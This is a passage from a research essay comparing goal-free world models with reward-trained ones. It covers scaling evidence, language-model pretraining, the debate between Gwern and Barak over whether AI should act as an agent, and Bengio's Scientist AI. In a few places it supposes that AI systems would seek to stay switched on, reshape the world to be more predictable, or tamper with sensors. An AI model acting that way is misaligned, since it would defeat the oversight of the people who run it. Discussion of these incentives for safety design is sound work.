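Running the model still takes a lot of compute. It generates 21 frames per second on one H100 graphics card, and Minecraft runs at 20, so a single imagined game takes about as long as a real one. The starting design generated only 0.8 frames per second, and later changes made it about 27 times faster and also improved the images. If ordinary engineering can change the compute a goal-free model needs that much, a comparison between complete systems could easily hide a twofold or threefold compute saving from reward.

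Dreamer 4 gives weak evidence that reward would add little at this size. Hafner and colleagues note that updating the whole transformer during the third phase, instead of keeping it frozen, brings small additional benefits but takes more compute. This fits the DreamerV3 ablation, in which reconstruction mattered more than reward. The evidence is weak because Hafner and colleagues give no figures for these benefits, and the frozen transformer had already learned from rewards in the second phase.

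"Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models" does not compare Dreamer 4 with a value-equivalent model of any size. The other agents it tests copy players instead of planning or practising inside a model. The results therefore show that a world model trained almost entirely on prediction can support a long and difficult task, but not how much less compute a reward-trained model would have needed.

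### Reward-trained models also improve with size

Reward-trained models also improve with scale, so scaling up won't necessarily close the gap. In *TD-MPC2* (2023), Hansen, Su and Wang trained five models with 1 million to 317 million parameters on 80 robot tasks, using the same settings throughout. Performance rose consistently with size. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls *TD-MPC2* the first paper on model-based reinforcement learning to report such a steady improvement over this range.

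The extra capacity may have helped because the 80 tasks involve different bodies, goals and kinds of action, so even a model that keeps only what matters for reward has a lot to learn. The largest of these models is only about a sixth the size of Dreamer 4's. TD-MPC2 also learns to predict its next latent state, so the trend isn't due to reward alone.

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) takes the opposite approach and adds tasks instead of parameters. Its agent, EZ-M, is a multi-task successor to EfficientZero with only 16 million parameters. It learns up to 14 tasks for a simulated humanoid at once, and the paper reports better sample efficiency than other agents. One would expect this if training for reward lets a small model leave things out. However, the main comparisons were with TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and two model-free agents. None of these is a goal-free model, which might have done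 as well at the same size.

Developers can also increasingly predict what they will gain from more reward training. For years this was an advantage of training on prediction, because developers could reliably forecast the results of large experiments from small ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found similar regularities for an agent trained for reward in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Small runs accurately predicted the performance of runs with up to 100 times as much computation, and the largest runs set a new record in Craftax. In that game, the best model size did not rise steadily with computation, so planning a large run is still harder than it is for language models. The agent has no world model, and nobody seems to have measured such regularities for value-equivalent models.

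### Video models need varied data to benefit from size

Developers have built much larger models that predict video. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, point to Meta's V-JEPA 2, DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos as evidence that large-scale training without rewards can produce useful simulators, including for robot planning. *WoW* (2025) reports results for a robot video model at three sizes. The version with 7 billion parameters performed 19.22% better than the one with 2 billion, and the version with 14 billion performed 5.91% better than the one with 7 billion. The gain per doubling in size was therefore about 10% in the first step and 6% in the second. Performance was still rising with more data at 2 million training samples.

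These figures measure prediction quality, and better predictions may not lead to better control. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) tested both prediction and control. For each of 26 Atari games, Kim recorded 100,000 steps of play by an expert agent. He trained transformers of different sizes to predict the next latent state and the reward, then trained policies inside these models and tested them in the real games.

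Larger models predicted better in some games and worse in others when each game had its own model. When one model learned all 26 games, larger models predicted better in every game, once they were big enough to fit the training data. Policies trained inside the shared model reached a median of 77% of the expert's performance, on a scale where random play scores 0%. Size therefore seems to help most when the data are varied, as they would be for a goal-free model meant to serve many tasks. Kim's model isn't strictly goal-free, because it also predicts rewards and its data come from an expert player.

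The size a model needs depends on what it predicts. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict how text-based environments respond to actions. In highly structured environments, models with 1.5 billion parameters captured most of what there was to learn, and larger ones improved only slightly. In open-ended environments, accuracy kept rising with size. Extra capacity may therefore soon stop helping a goal-free model of a warehouse, but it may always help a model of a city.

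### Language models learn from prediction first

Language models are far larger than any of these systems, and their developers similarly train them first on prediction and then on reward. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. Pretraining is roughly like building a goal-free world model, and reinforcement learning is like training a policy on top of it.

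In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues similarly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. If they are right, reward is a good way to teach a model to use what it knows about the world, but a poor source of that knowledge.

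A simple calculation shows why. Developers measure prediction by log-perplexity, which is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. A score of 0.76 means the model is surprised by about 1.1 bits per token on average, so 10,000 tokens contain about 11,000 bits that it didn't already know.

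A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

The reward for a 10,000-token attempt with a 50% pass rate provides one bit of information, while predicting a text of the same length provides up to 11,000 bits. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of prediction, because much of the information in a text is random or useless, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, and the reward measures exactly what the developer wants to improve.

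The table also shows how much reward training depends on what the model already knows. If better pretraining raises the pass rate from 1% to 50%, each attempt provides about 12 times as much information. A language model with no pretraining would almost never solve a hard problem, so it would learn almost nothing from its rewards. The corridor agent has the same difficulty before it first reaches the end.

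### How language-model developers divide their effort

Developers rarely publish how they divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the forum discussion *tdko s shortform*, tdko reports that xAI said it had used similar amounts of computation on each for its Grok model. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending, which suggests that the share was still small at most companies. The evidence is thin, but none of it suggests that training for reward has made pretraining unnecessary.

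OpenAI's data on pretraining give a better idea of what each stage contributes. In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was not in their training data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so it tracks the goal-free part of training separately. The summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

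Between 2023 and late 2025, most of OpenAI's progress came from later training and from models that reason before they answer, rather than from better prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexity, and attributes nearly all the gains in that period to these two changes. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

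Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much pretraining contributed to progress in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%), so roughly half the progress came from outside pretraining. Some of that half may come from longer reasoning, which isn't an effect of reward alone.

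Pretraining, the goal-free stage, still has room to improve, and prediction has improved much faster since early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

The reason for the faster fall is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster rate might not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other measures of capability don't show the same break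 in trend. METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This gap between prediction and capability resembles the objective mismatch in small world models, where better prediction doesn't always improve performance equally.

Better data can also greatly reduce the computation needed to train a predictive model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the data cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in the model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Neither required a reward in the pretraining loss, although people had selected and filtered the text. Reductions of that size are larger than most of the single-task gaps between reward-trained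 agents and DreamerV3, but the models were small, and better data might also help reward-trained models.

### A language model trained to predict environments

The analogy is closer when the language model learns to predict how an environment responds to actions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) built two such models, one with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active at a time) and one with 397 billion (17 billion active). They cover seven kinds of environment, including web search, the command line, software projects and Android phones. For example, the models predict what the terminal will print after a command, or a text description of the next screen after a tap on a button.

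The models first trained on recorded interactions from a dataset of more than 10 million. They then learned to reason step by step before predicting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that matched the real environment, as judged by fixed rules and a scoring guide. This reward depends on accuracy, not on completing the agent's task, so it doesn't train the model to ignore details irrelevant to the task. However, the scoring guide still determines which mistakes count most.

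The Qwen Team used the result as a simulator for other agents to practise in, and those agents improved more than they did from real environments alone. This was partly because the developers could deliberately make the simulator difficult, for instance by having it return only part of a search result so that the agent had to look further. The team also trained agents to predict environments before training them on reward, which improved results on seven benchmarks.

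So learning to predict an environment can make a large agent better at acting in it. The improvement alone doesn't show whether an equal amount of extra reward training would have helped as much. The Qwen Team also write that they don't build world models to reduce costs, and they report no comparison with a value-equivalent model.

### Where the analogy fails

Text contains less irrelevant detail than video. People mostly write about things that matter to them, so a description of a drive to work mentions the traffic jam but not the shape of every cloud. A language model can therefore predict everything in its data and waste relatively little capacity, while a video model also uses capacity to predict the clouds. The success of pretraining on text may make goal-free training look more efficient than it would be for a robot.

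Text also records what people decided to do. A model that predicts the next line of a program is copying a programmer as well as learning how programs work, so pretraining teaches a policy along with knowledge of the world. Dreamer 4, by contrast, takes the players' actions as inputs in its first training phase and learns to copy them in the second, through a separate loss. We therefore can't credit everything pretraining achieves in language models to goal-free prediction of an environment.

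Reinforcement learning also usually changes the language model's weights, so the resulting model is no longer goal-free. The safety proposals need a predictor that stays unchanged after the first stage. The difference between 127 and 149 is a concern for them because it suggests that a predictor performs much worse without reward training. Dreamer 4 shows a possible way around this. It trained a policy on top of a frozen transformer, and updating the rest of the model improved performance only slightly. But nobody has shown that this works as well for a language model.

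Language models don't show whether reward could replace most of the prediction in training, because developers add reward after training them on prediction. This shows how much reward adds to a predictor, but a real test would require a model of similar size trained on reward from the start.

### Which way the gap moves

The performance gap between goal-free and reward-trained models of the same size probably narrows as they grow, because a larger model has to leave out less. Kim's shared Atari model and the small benefit from updating all of Dreamer 4 are consistent with this. But TD-MPC2, which is trained for reward, also improved with size. If both kinds of model improve equally fast, the gap will stay the same.

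The supply of data probably favours goal-free models at large sizes. Larger models need more data, and there is far more plain video than video with actions and rewards. Dreamer 4 learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions from video that had no action labels. A developer who trains only on reward can't use most of the available video and may run out of suitable data first.

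Of the savings from training for reward, the saving in computation seems most likely to last as models grow. Even a goal-free model with plenty of capacity has to process the irrelevant parts of every frame, in training and often in use. A developer who cares about only a few tasks could perhaps get the same performance from a much smaller reward-trained model, as EZ-M suggests. For a general-purpose model, the saving should be smaller, because more of what it observes will matter for some task. No study has measured any of these trends directly, so they remain predictions.

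To settle the question, researchers would have to train a goal-free and a value-equivalent version of the same agent at several sizes, for example 20 million, 200 million and 2 billion parameters, and keep everything else the same. They would then measure the computation each version needs to reach a given score and calculate

R = C_goal-free / C_value-equivalent

at each size. If R were 10 for the smallest models, 4 for the middle ones and 1.5 for the largest, the gap would be closing. If it stayed at 4, goal-free developers would pay four times as much at every size, and scale would not help them.

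Suitable data now exist for at least the smaller models. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) introduced MMBench2, which has 427 hours of video from 210 control tasks, with every action and reward labeled. It sets aside ten of the tasks for testing, so researchers could compare how well the two versions handle tasks they weren't trained on. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MMBench, the earlier benchmark MMBench2 builds on, runs every episode to a fixed length. If researchers keep that rule, a goal-free model can't pick up hints about reward from when an episode ends, as DreamerV2 could in Atari. But MMBench2 has only about 23 million frames, an eighth as many as Dreamer 4 learned from, which may be too few for a model with 2 billion parameters.

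A simpler test would be to repeat Dreamer 4's second phase without letting the action and reward losses update the transformer. If the agent still made iron pickaxes in about 29% of episodes, reward would have contributed little to the world model at that size. This test would not show how well a value-equivalent model would do, but it would need only one change to an existing system.

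## Does a system without goals learn more slowly because it cannot choose its data?

A system that acts can collect the example that would help it most, so it may need less data than a model that learns from a fixed dataset to reach the same accuracy. This possible disadvantage of goal-free design would remain even if the training loss made no difference. Its size depends on how often the system needs to choose its data, and choosing data doesn't always require a goal.

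### Gwern's case for agents

The best-known argument that passive systems learn worse is in Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. An agent AI acts by itself and learns from the results.

Part of the argument is economic. If a person takes up half the time needed to make a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Customers also want results, such as arriving at a destination, more than advice, such as good directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise attributes the current push towards agents to business sense and user demand.

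The rest of the argument is that agents also learn better, because they can make choices about their own computation and training. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from and how large a step to take after each one. It can also search for a better network design, request new data, or run experiments. For example, an image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more photos of cats, and a system that can request data can get them.

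Gwern thinks passively collected data have gaps that more of the same data won't fill. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model that learns only from experts may never learn what happens after such a mistake. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so its records may contain no successes. An agent can instead repeat its best attempt and vary it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to professional level, and only became superhuman by playing against itself.

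But many of the choices on Gwern's list don't require a goal in the outside world. Every transformer uses attention, which can be trained with a prediction loss alone. Bengio and colleagues note that developers could even use reinforcement learning to tune a predictor's training settings, since each run would still process a static dataset inside the computer. A goal-free model mainly gives up the choice of what to observe next.

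### The superset argument

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools:

1. An agent can behave exactly like a tool, by taking no action except to answer.
2. Where acting doesn't help, the agent can do this and perform equally well.
3. Where acting helps, the agent can act and perform better.
4. The best agent therefore always matches or beats the best tool.

In symbols, if T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and J(s) the score of strategy s, then

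max J(s) over A ≥ max J(s) over T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best strategies in each set, and training has to find them. A larger set usually takes longer to search. Gwern recognises this and adds two conditions: the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration. Gwern also concedes that an agent's sample efficiency "can be better or worse", because the agent uses some of its data learning to make the extra choices, and that training may need much more computation. Gwern's firm claim is about long-run performance, so the proof doesn't show which system learns faster from a limited budget.

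The proof also assumes that both systems are judged by the same score, J. If J measures how well a system predicts everything it observes, the best agent is one that acts only to improve those predictions. An agent that acts to win a game has a different J and may predict worse than a tool. For example, MuZero plays Atari very well, but its model can't reconstruct the screen.

Finally, the larger set includes strategies in which a person writes a fixed rule for choosing data, such as "measure whatever the model is least sure about". A predictor with such a rule gets some of the benefit of choosing its data without learning any goal. The superset argument is therefore a good reason to let results guide data collection, but it does little to justify training a world model on reward.

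### How much choosing can save

Suppose a commuter has 80 days to find the fastest of eight routes. The best takes 30 minutes on average, the next best 34, and the other six 50 each. Daily times on every route have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A fixed plan tries each route for 10 days. An adaptive plan tries each for four days, keeps the two that look fastest, and divides the remaining 48 days between them.

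| Plan | Days on each of the two fastest routes | Days on each slow route | Chance of picking the best route | Standard error for each slow route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 10 | 81% | 3.2 minutes |
| Adaptive | Usually 28 | Usually 4 | About 92% | Usually 5.0 minutes |

The fixed plan would need about 200 days to reach 92%. But the adaptive plan gives less information about the slow routes, which matters if the commuter later moves house and one of them becomes useful. A goal-free model is supposed to handle such changes. Gwern accepts that equal sampling is ideal for estimating every option with equal precision, provided all the options are equally noisy.

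Choosing data helps even without a task when some quantities vary more than others, as they usually do. Suppose travel times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes on the ring road and 10 minutes on the bridge, and the aim is to estimate both averages well. With 60 trips split evenly, the variances of the two estimates add up to 3.5. With 10 trips on the ring road and 50 on the bridge, they add up to 2.4. An even split would need 87 trips to do as well.

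Savings can be far larger when each result rules out many possibilities at once. Suppose the bridge jams at the same moment every morning, some time between 7:00 and 8:04, and the commuter wants to find that moment to within a minute. A plan fixed in advance has to test all 63 minute marks between those times, one per trip. A commuter who tests the middle of the remaining interval each time needs only six trips. Finding the moment to within a second takes 3,839 trips with the fixed plan and 12 with repeated halving. Gwern cites a theoretical result with this pattern, in which the number of samples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

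The commuter can get most of this saving without choosing a new departure time after every trip. If friends drive several test cars each morning, the commuter can choose the departure times in batches.

| Rounds of choosing | Trips per round | Total trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

A second round saves 49 of the 57 trips that full adaptivity would save. So training a model on a fixed dataset, using it to choose more data, and then training it again could recover much of the advantage in problems like this one.

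Real problems are noisier, and the benefit of choosing data carefully varies. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) calls data from a random policy highly inefficient for training a world model, and reports that a better exploration signal made learning faster and more accurate in a small grid world. But *SynAct* (2026), which trains language-model agents with expert feedback on selected decisions, found that the selection rule hardly mattered on average. Gains ranged from 6.6 to 7.6 percentage points across selection rules, a statistically insignificant spread, and choosing decisions at random was a strong baseline. The paper attributes this to a strong expert being helpful wherever it gives feedback. The selection rule mattered more on tasks where every attempt had failed, because a rule based on success had nothing to select.

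### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who teaches AI safety at Harvard, doubts that most of a system's intelligence comes from agency. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift. A weak person driving one can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and the forklift together. A language model could similarly supply intelligence to a person or an AI agent that supplies the goals. Developers can add the agent afterwards through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or just a prompt.

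Barak also replied directly to Gwern, agreeing that agents are useful and that companies will build them. But he argues that training for prediction on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, and he estimates that the pretrained predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5. He argues that a developer who wants 3.6 trillion gradient steps can't get them by having a model act and wait for rewards, because at one second per action that would take 114,000 years. A million copies acting at once could finish in six weeks, but running that many is feasible in a simulator and not on real roads.

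Gwern and Barak disagree less than their titles suggest. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but recommends it for learning to control complex things. The key question is whether a predictor trained on static data will lack knowledge it could have gained only by acting. Barak's argument about computation doesn't settle this, because a trillion more examples of ordinary driving may still contain no skids.

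Patel and Han traced a twelvefold saving in computation to better datasets, which supports Gwern's view that the choice of data matters a great deal. But people chose the data, and the models that benefited were ordinary predictors.

### After the growth of reinforcement learning

If xAI did use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, Barak's 99.9% is out of date for at least some models. The use of reinforcement learning is also widening, as Gwern predicted on economic grounds. In the interview *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki discussed extending it from problems with easily checked answers to longer tasks.

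The learning argument has gained less support. During reinforcement learning, a language model produces its own data, and its attempts can reach situations that no text describes, as AlphaGo's games did. But developers usually choose the problems, so the model has only limited control over its data. The model also starts as a predictor trained on static text, and without that training it would earn too few rewards to learn from.

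Barak's broader view has held up better than his number. According to *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 2 Modern LLM Training*, Chen's notes on a lecture from Barak's course, the methods that succeeded for language models were those that could scale with more data and computation. Prediction still scales, as the rapid fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity during 2026 shows, but reinforcement learning increasingly does too, so scalability no longer favours prediction alone. Acting most plausibly adds skills and fills gaps in static data, so a goal-free model would be at a disadvantage mainly in poorly recorded areas.

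### Curiosity and experimental design

A system can try to fill such gaps without a task, most simply through active learning with a fixed rule for choosing data. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reviews the use of this method in models that predict the energy of a group of atoms. The model first trains on a few slow, accurate quantum-mechanical calculations. A program then proposes new arrangements of atoms, picks one for which the model's prediction is uncertain, runs the slow calculation on it and retrains the model. The program doesn't have to plan ahead, and it doesn't treat any arrangement of atoms as a success.

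Many selection rules aim for information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about which theory is true:

IG(e) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | o) ]

where e is the experiment, θ the unknown theory, o the outcome, H the uncertainty in bits, and E an average over possible outcomes. Suppose the commuter thinks it equally likely that school traffic or a ferry timetable causes the jams, which is one bit of uncertainty. On a school holiday when the ferry runs, the school theory gives a 10% chance of a jam and the ferry theory 90%. Driving that day gains 0.53 bits on average. On a normal day both theories predict a jam with the same probability, so driving gains nothing. The rule picks the holiday, and it doesn't favour either outcome.

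Curiosity methods train a policy to seek information. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes several. VIME rewards an agent for what it learns about the environment's dynamics. Plan2Explore trains several predictors and rewards the agent for reaching states where they disagree. It trains the policy inside the world model. The paper's own method, DySCOVER, sends a robot to collect views that will improve its vision model.

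An agent whose curiosity reward is based on prediction error could watch the noisy screen in the corridor forever, because nobody can predict random bits. *Curiosity-Critic* addresses this by estimating how much error will remain after learning and rewarding only the improvement that is still possible.

The world model can stay goal-free while such a policy explores, as in Keller and colleagues' experiments, but the policy itself has a goal. Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. An explorer that plans many steps ahead could prefer outcomes that let it keep exploring, such as keeping its sensors and staying switched on. Bengio and colleagues warn against maximising accuracy over the long term, since an AI could do so by making the world more predictable. A traffic predictor with that objective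 would score better if the city closed the bridge, because an empty bridge is easy to predict.

The rule that selects data can also be trained towards a goal. *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (2026) replaces the usual fixed rule for choosing biology experiments with one that learns from the results, through a form of reinforcement learning, to maximise the total number of discoveries. The predictor may be no different, but the rule that chooses its data is now trained to maximise reward over many steps.

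### Experiment selection in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to design experiments without becoming an agent. It would use its probability-weighted theories to propose experiments with high information gain. Humans would carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. A guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical proposals.

There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the Scientist AI proposal calls for training a generator that proposes an experiment more often the more informative it is likely to be. To train the generator efficiently, developers would first build a network that estimates information gain from simulated results. For each candidate experiment, the Scientist AI would sample a theory from its distribution, then sample an outcome that the theory predicts. Repeating this many times would show which experiments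 tend to distinguish between the theories, before anyone runs one.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that the generator's objective could lead to tampering, because an experiment that corrupts a sensor might appear to produce a lot of information. They would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is reasoning about.

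A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets stricter conditions for the predictor. Each training run must use a fixed dataset. Developers can add observations made after deployment only to a larger dataset for a later run, and they can't choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after deployment. The current run therefore never rewards the predictor for influencing which data people collect next. Separate code makes any choices outside the predictor, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

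Under these rules, the predictor still counts as goal-free even if another component selects its experiments. The complete system is harder to classify because it prefers informative experiments to uninformative ones. However, it doesn't carry them out, and scoring one experiment at a time gives it little incentive to seek resources or influence. The 2026 paper also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor's later effects, and it does not analyze such attacks. An experiment generator would have to meet that condition too, so its safety needs a separate argument.

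How much this arrangement slows learning depends on the pace of the work. A laboratory that runs a few large batches of experiments a year could retrain between batches and, as in the bridge example, lose little by not choosing a new experiment after every result. A robot exploring a building makes thousands of choices an hour, too many for a person to approve. Its developer would need either a fixed rule for exploring that works well enough or a trained explorer with its own goal.

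## Can a little task information recover the savings without giving the model a goal?

A developer can also keep a prediction loss and use some knowledge of the task to decide what the model must predict. Value-aware losses do this with a value estimate derived from reward. Other designs use hints that are easier to obtain, such as which part of a web page an agent relied on, or a person's list of relevant objects. Several of these designs beat full prediction of observations. However, those that keep reward out of the loss usually save effort by not modeling much of the world.

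### Predicting only what an agent used

A language agent reads text, such as search results, and writes a response that contains its next action. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. Their method, Decision-Guided Selective World Modeling (DGS-WM), adds a loss for predicting only part of what the environment returns. An earlier method, ECHO, adds a loss for predicting all of it.

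DGS-WM splits each observation into sentences or blocks of a web page. It gives the agent one piece at a time and measures how probable the agent's actual next response becomes:

s_j = (1/|u|) log π(u | h, a, c_j)

where c_j is the piece, h the history, a the last action, u the response and |u| its length in tokens. The method keeps the pieces that score more than half a standard deviation above the average for that observation. In one example, the agent had to find out where the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. Its search returned 27 sentences, and DGS-WM kept two.

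The method also adjusts how strongly the agent learns each target. The weight is 1 − q, where q is the typical probability the agent already gives to each token of the selected text. If q is 0.9, the weight is 0.1, so the agent learns little from text it can already predict.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly or shopping tasks completed. Multi-step questions require the agent to combine several facts.

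| Agent and test | GRPO only | With full prediction (ECHO) | With selected prediction (DGS-WM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, single-step questions | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| 1.7 billion, multi-step questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| 1.7 billion, WebShop (online shopping) | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| 8 billion, single-step questions | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| 8 billion, multi-step questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
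| 8 billion, WebShop | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

DGS-WM did best in every row, and again on questions with three other language models and three other reinforcement learning algorithms. Its largest gain over ECHO on questions, 4.4 points, is less certain than it looks because the average counts four sets of questions equally, regardless of size. More than half of the gain comes from the smallest set, where DGS-WM got 12 more answers right out of 125. Selection and weighting both helped, since the score on the same multi-step questions fell to 20.3 without selection and to 21.7 without weighting.

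These gains are in performance, not computation. During training, DGS-WM has to score the agent's response once for every piece of the observation, and one product page had 64 pieces. It adds no computation after training.

### Predicting what an agent needs to know

The next observation may not contain what an agent needs. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, an agent that heats a cup reads only that it has heated the cup, not that the microwave door can stay shut or that the cup stays in its hand.

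In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply such facts with Agent-Authored World Modeling (AAWM). For each recorded situation, the agent writes down three beliefs about how the environment works and three open questions. A search program finds three recorded transitions relevant to each belief and question. A language model with 30 billion parameters then corrects the beliefs, answers the questions where it can, and writes a short paragraph. The agent learns to predict that paragraph from the situation. For the cup, the paragraph included both missing facts.

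The baseline agent learned to predict the next observation or, in WebShop, a summary of it. In the main tests, all the agents then copied 32 successful runs and trained with GRPO. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | No prediction stage | Next observation | AAWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 84.6 | 86.7 | 90.1 |
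| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 70.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 |
| Four AgentGym environments, 1.5 billion, copying but no GRPO | 61.1 | 59.6 | 69.3 |
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion, GRPO but no copying | 71.6 | 13.2 | 70.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion, GRPO but no copying | 58.6 | 54.2 | 63.8 |

AAWM beat next-observation prediction in every test. But without the copying stage, AAWM did no better than plain reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, and next-observation prediction did far worse than either.

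That collapse suggests the comparison may exaggerate the disadvantage of goal-free prediction. In both AAWM and DGS-WM, the same network predicts and acts, so learning to predict irrelevant text can damage its ability to act. A separate goal-free world model with a policy trained on top of it should avoid this problem, though neither study tested one.

AAWM used 46% fewer target tokens than the baseline in ALFWorld and 71% fewer in WebShop, because it wrote one paragraph per situation while the baseline predicted the results of four actions. AAWM still outperformed the baseline when both trained on the same number of target tokens. But writing the ALFWorld paragraphs took about 51 million tokens of model input and output, and saved only about 3 million target tokens. The paragraphs only have to be written once, and reading a token takes less computation than training on it, but the method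 doesn't clearly save computation overall.

### How many predictions a model needs

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured more directly what a reward adds to a model. Vakalis trained a Dreamer-style model on images that depended on four known variables and a more conspicuous distraction, then used a linear readout to check which variables the model's latent state contained.

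The result depended on how many independent predictions the model had to make. Suppose a commuter's travel time is 10 + 2q + 3w minutes, where q is the length of the queue and w is how wet the road is. A model trained only to predict travel time has to learn the combination 2q + 3w, but it doesn't have to distinguish delays caused by traffic from delays caused by rain. Predicting the same time in seconds as well requires no further information. Predicting braking distance, which depends on w but not q, adds a second independent combination, and the two predictions together determine both q and w.

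For targets that are weighted sums of the variables, Vakalis counts the independent predictions as

r = rank(UᵀΣU)

where each column of U holds the weights for one prediction, and Σ describes how the variables vary together. As r went from one to four, the model learned one, two, three and then four independent combinations. Giving a single prediction more weight in the loss did not add a second. The same pattern appeared when the predictions went through the model's value head, the small network that predicts value, though the count there is an average over three training runs. The share of variation in the four variables that the readout recovered rose from 0.11 with one prediction to 0.545 with four.

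A reward adds nothing if ordinary prediction already supplies the same information. When all four variables were visible in every image, a model trained only to reconstruct images learned all four, and neither a reward nor a larger set of values improved on that. This may help explain why blocking reward errors made little difference to DreamerV2 on most Atari games, although Vakalis did not test those games.

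A model trained on ordinary prediction can also fail to learn an important variable because it barely affects the loss. In another environment, one variable was visible only in the relationship between successive observations. Learning it would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%, and the model didn't learn it. When Vakalis added a head to predict the variable, the readout recovered 78% of the variable's variation in one training run. In a second run, the model memorized its training examples instead, until Vakalis increased the weight on the new prediction tenfold.

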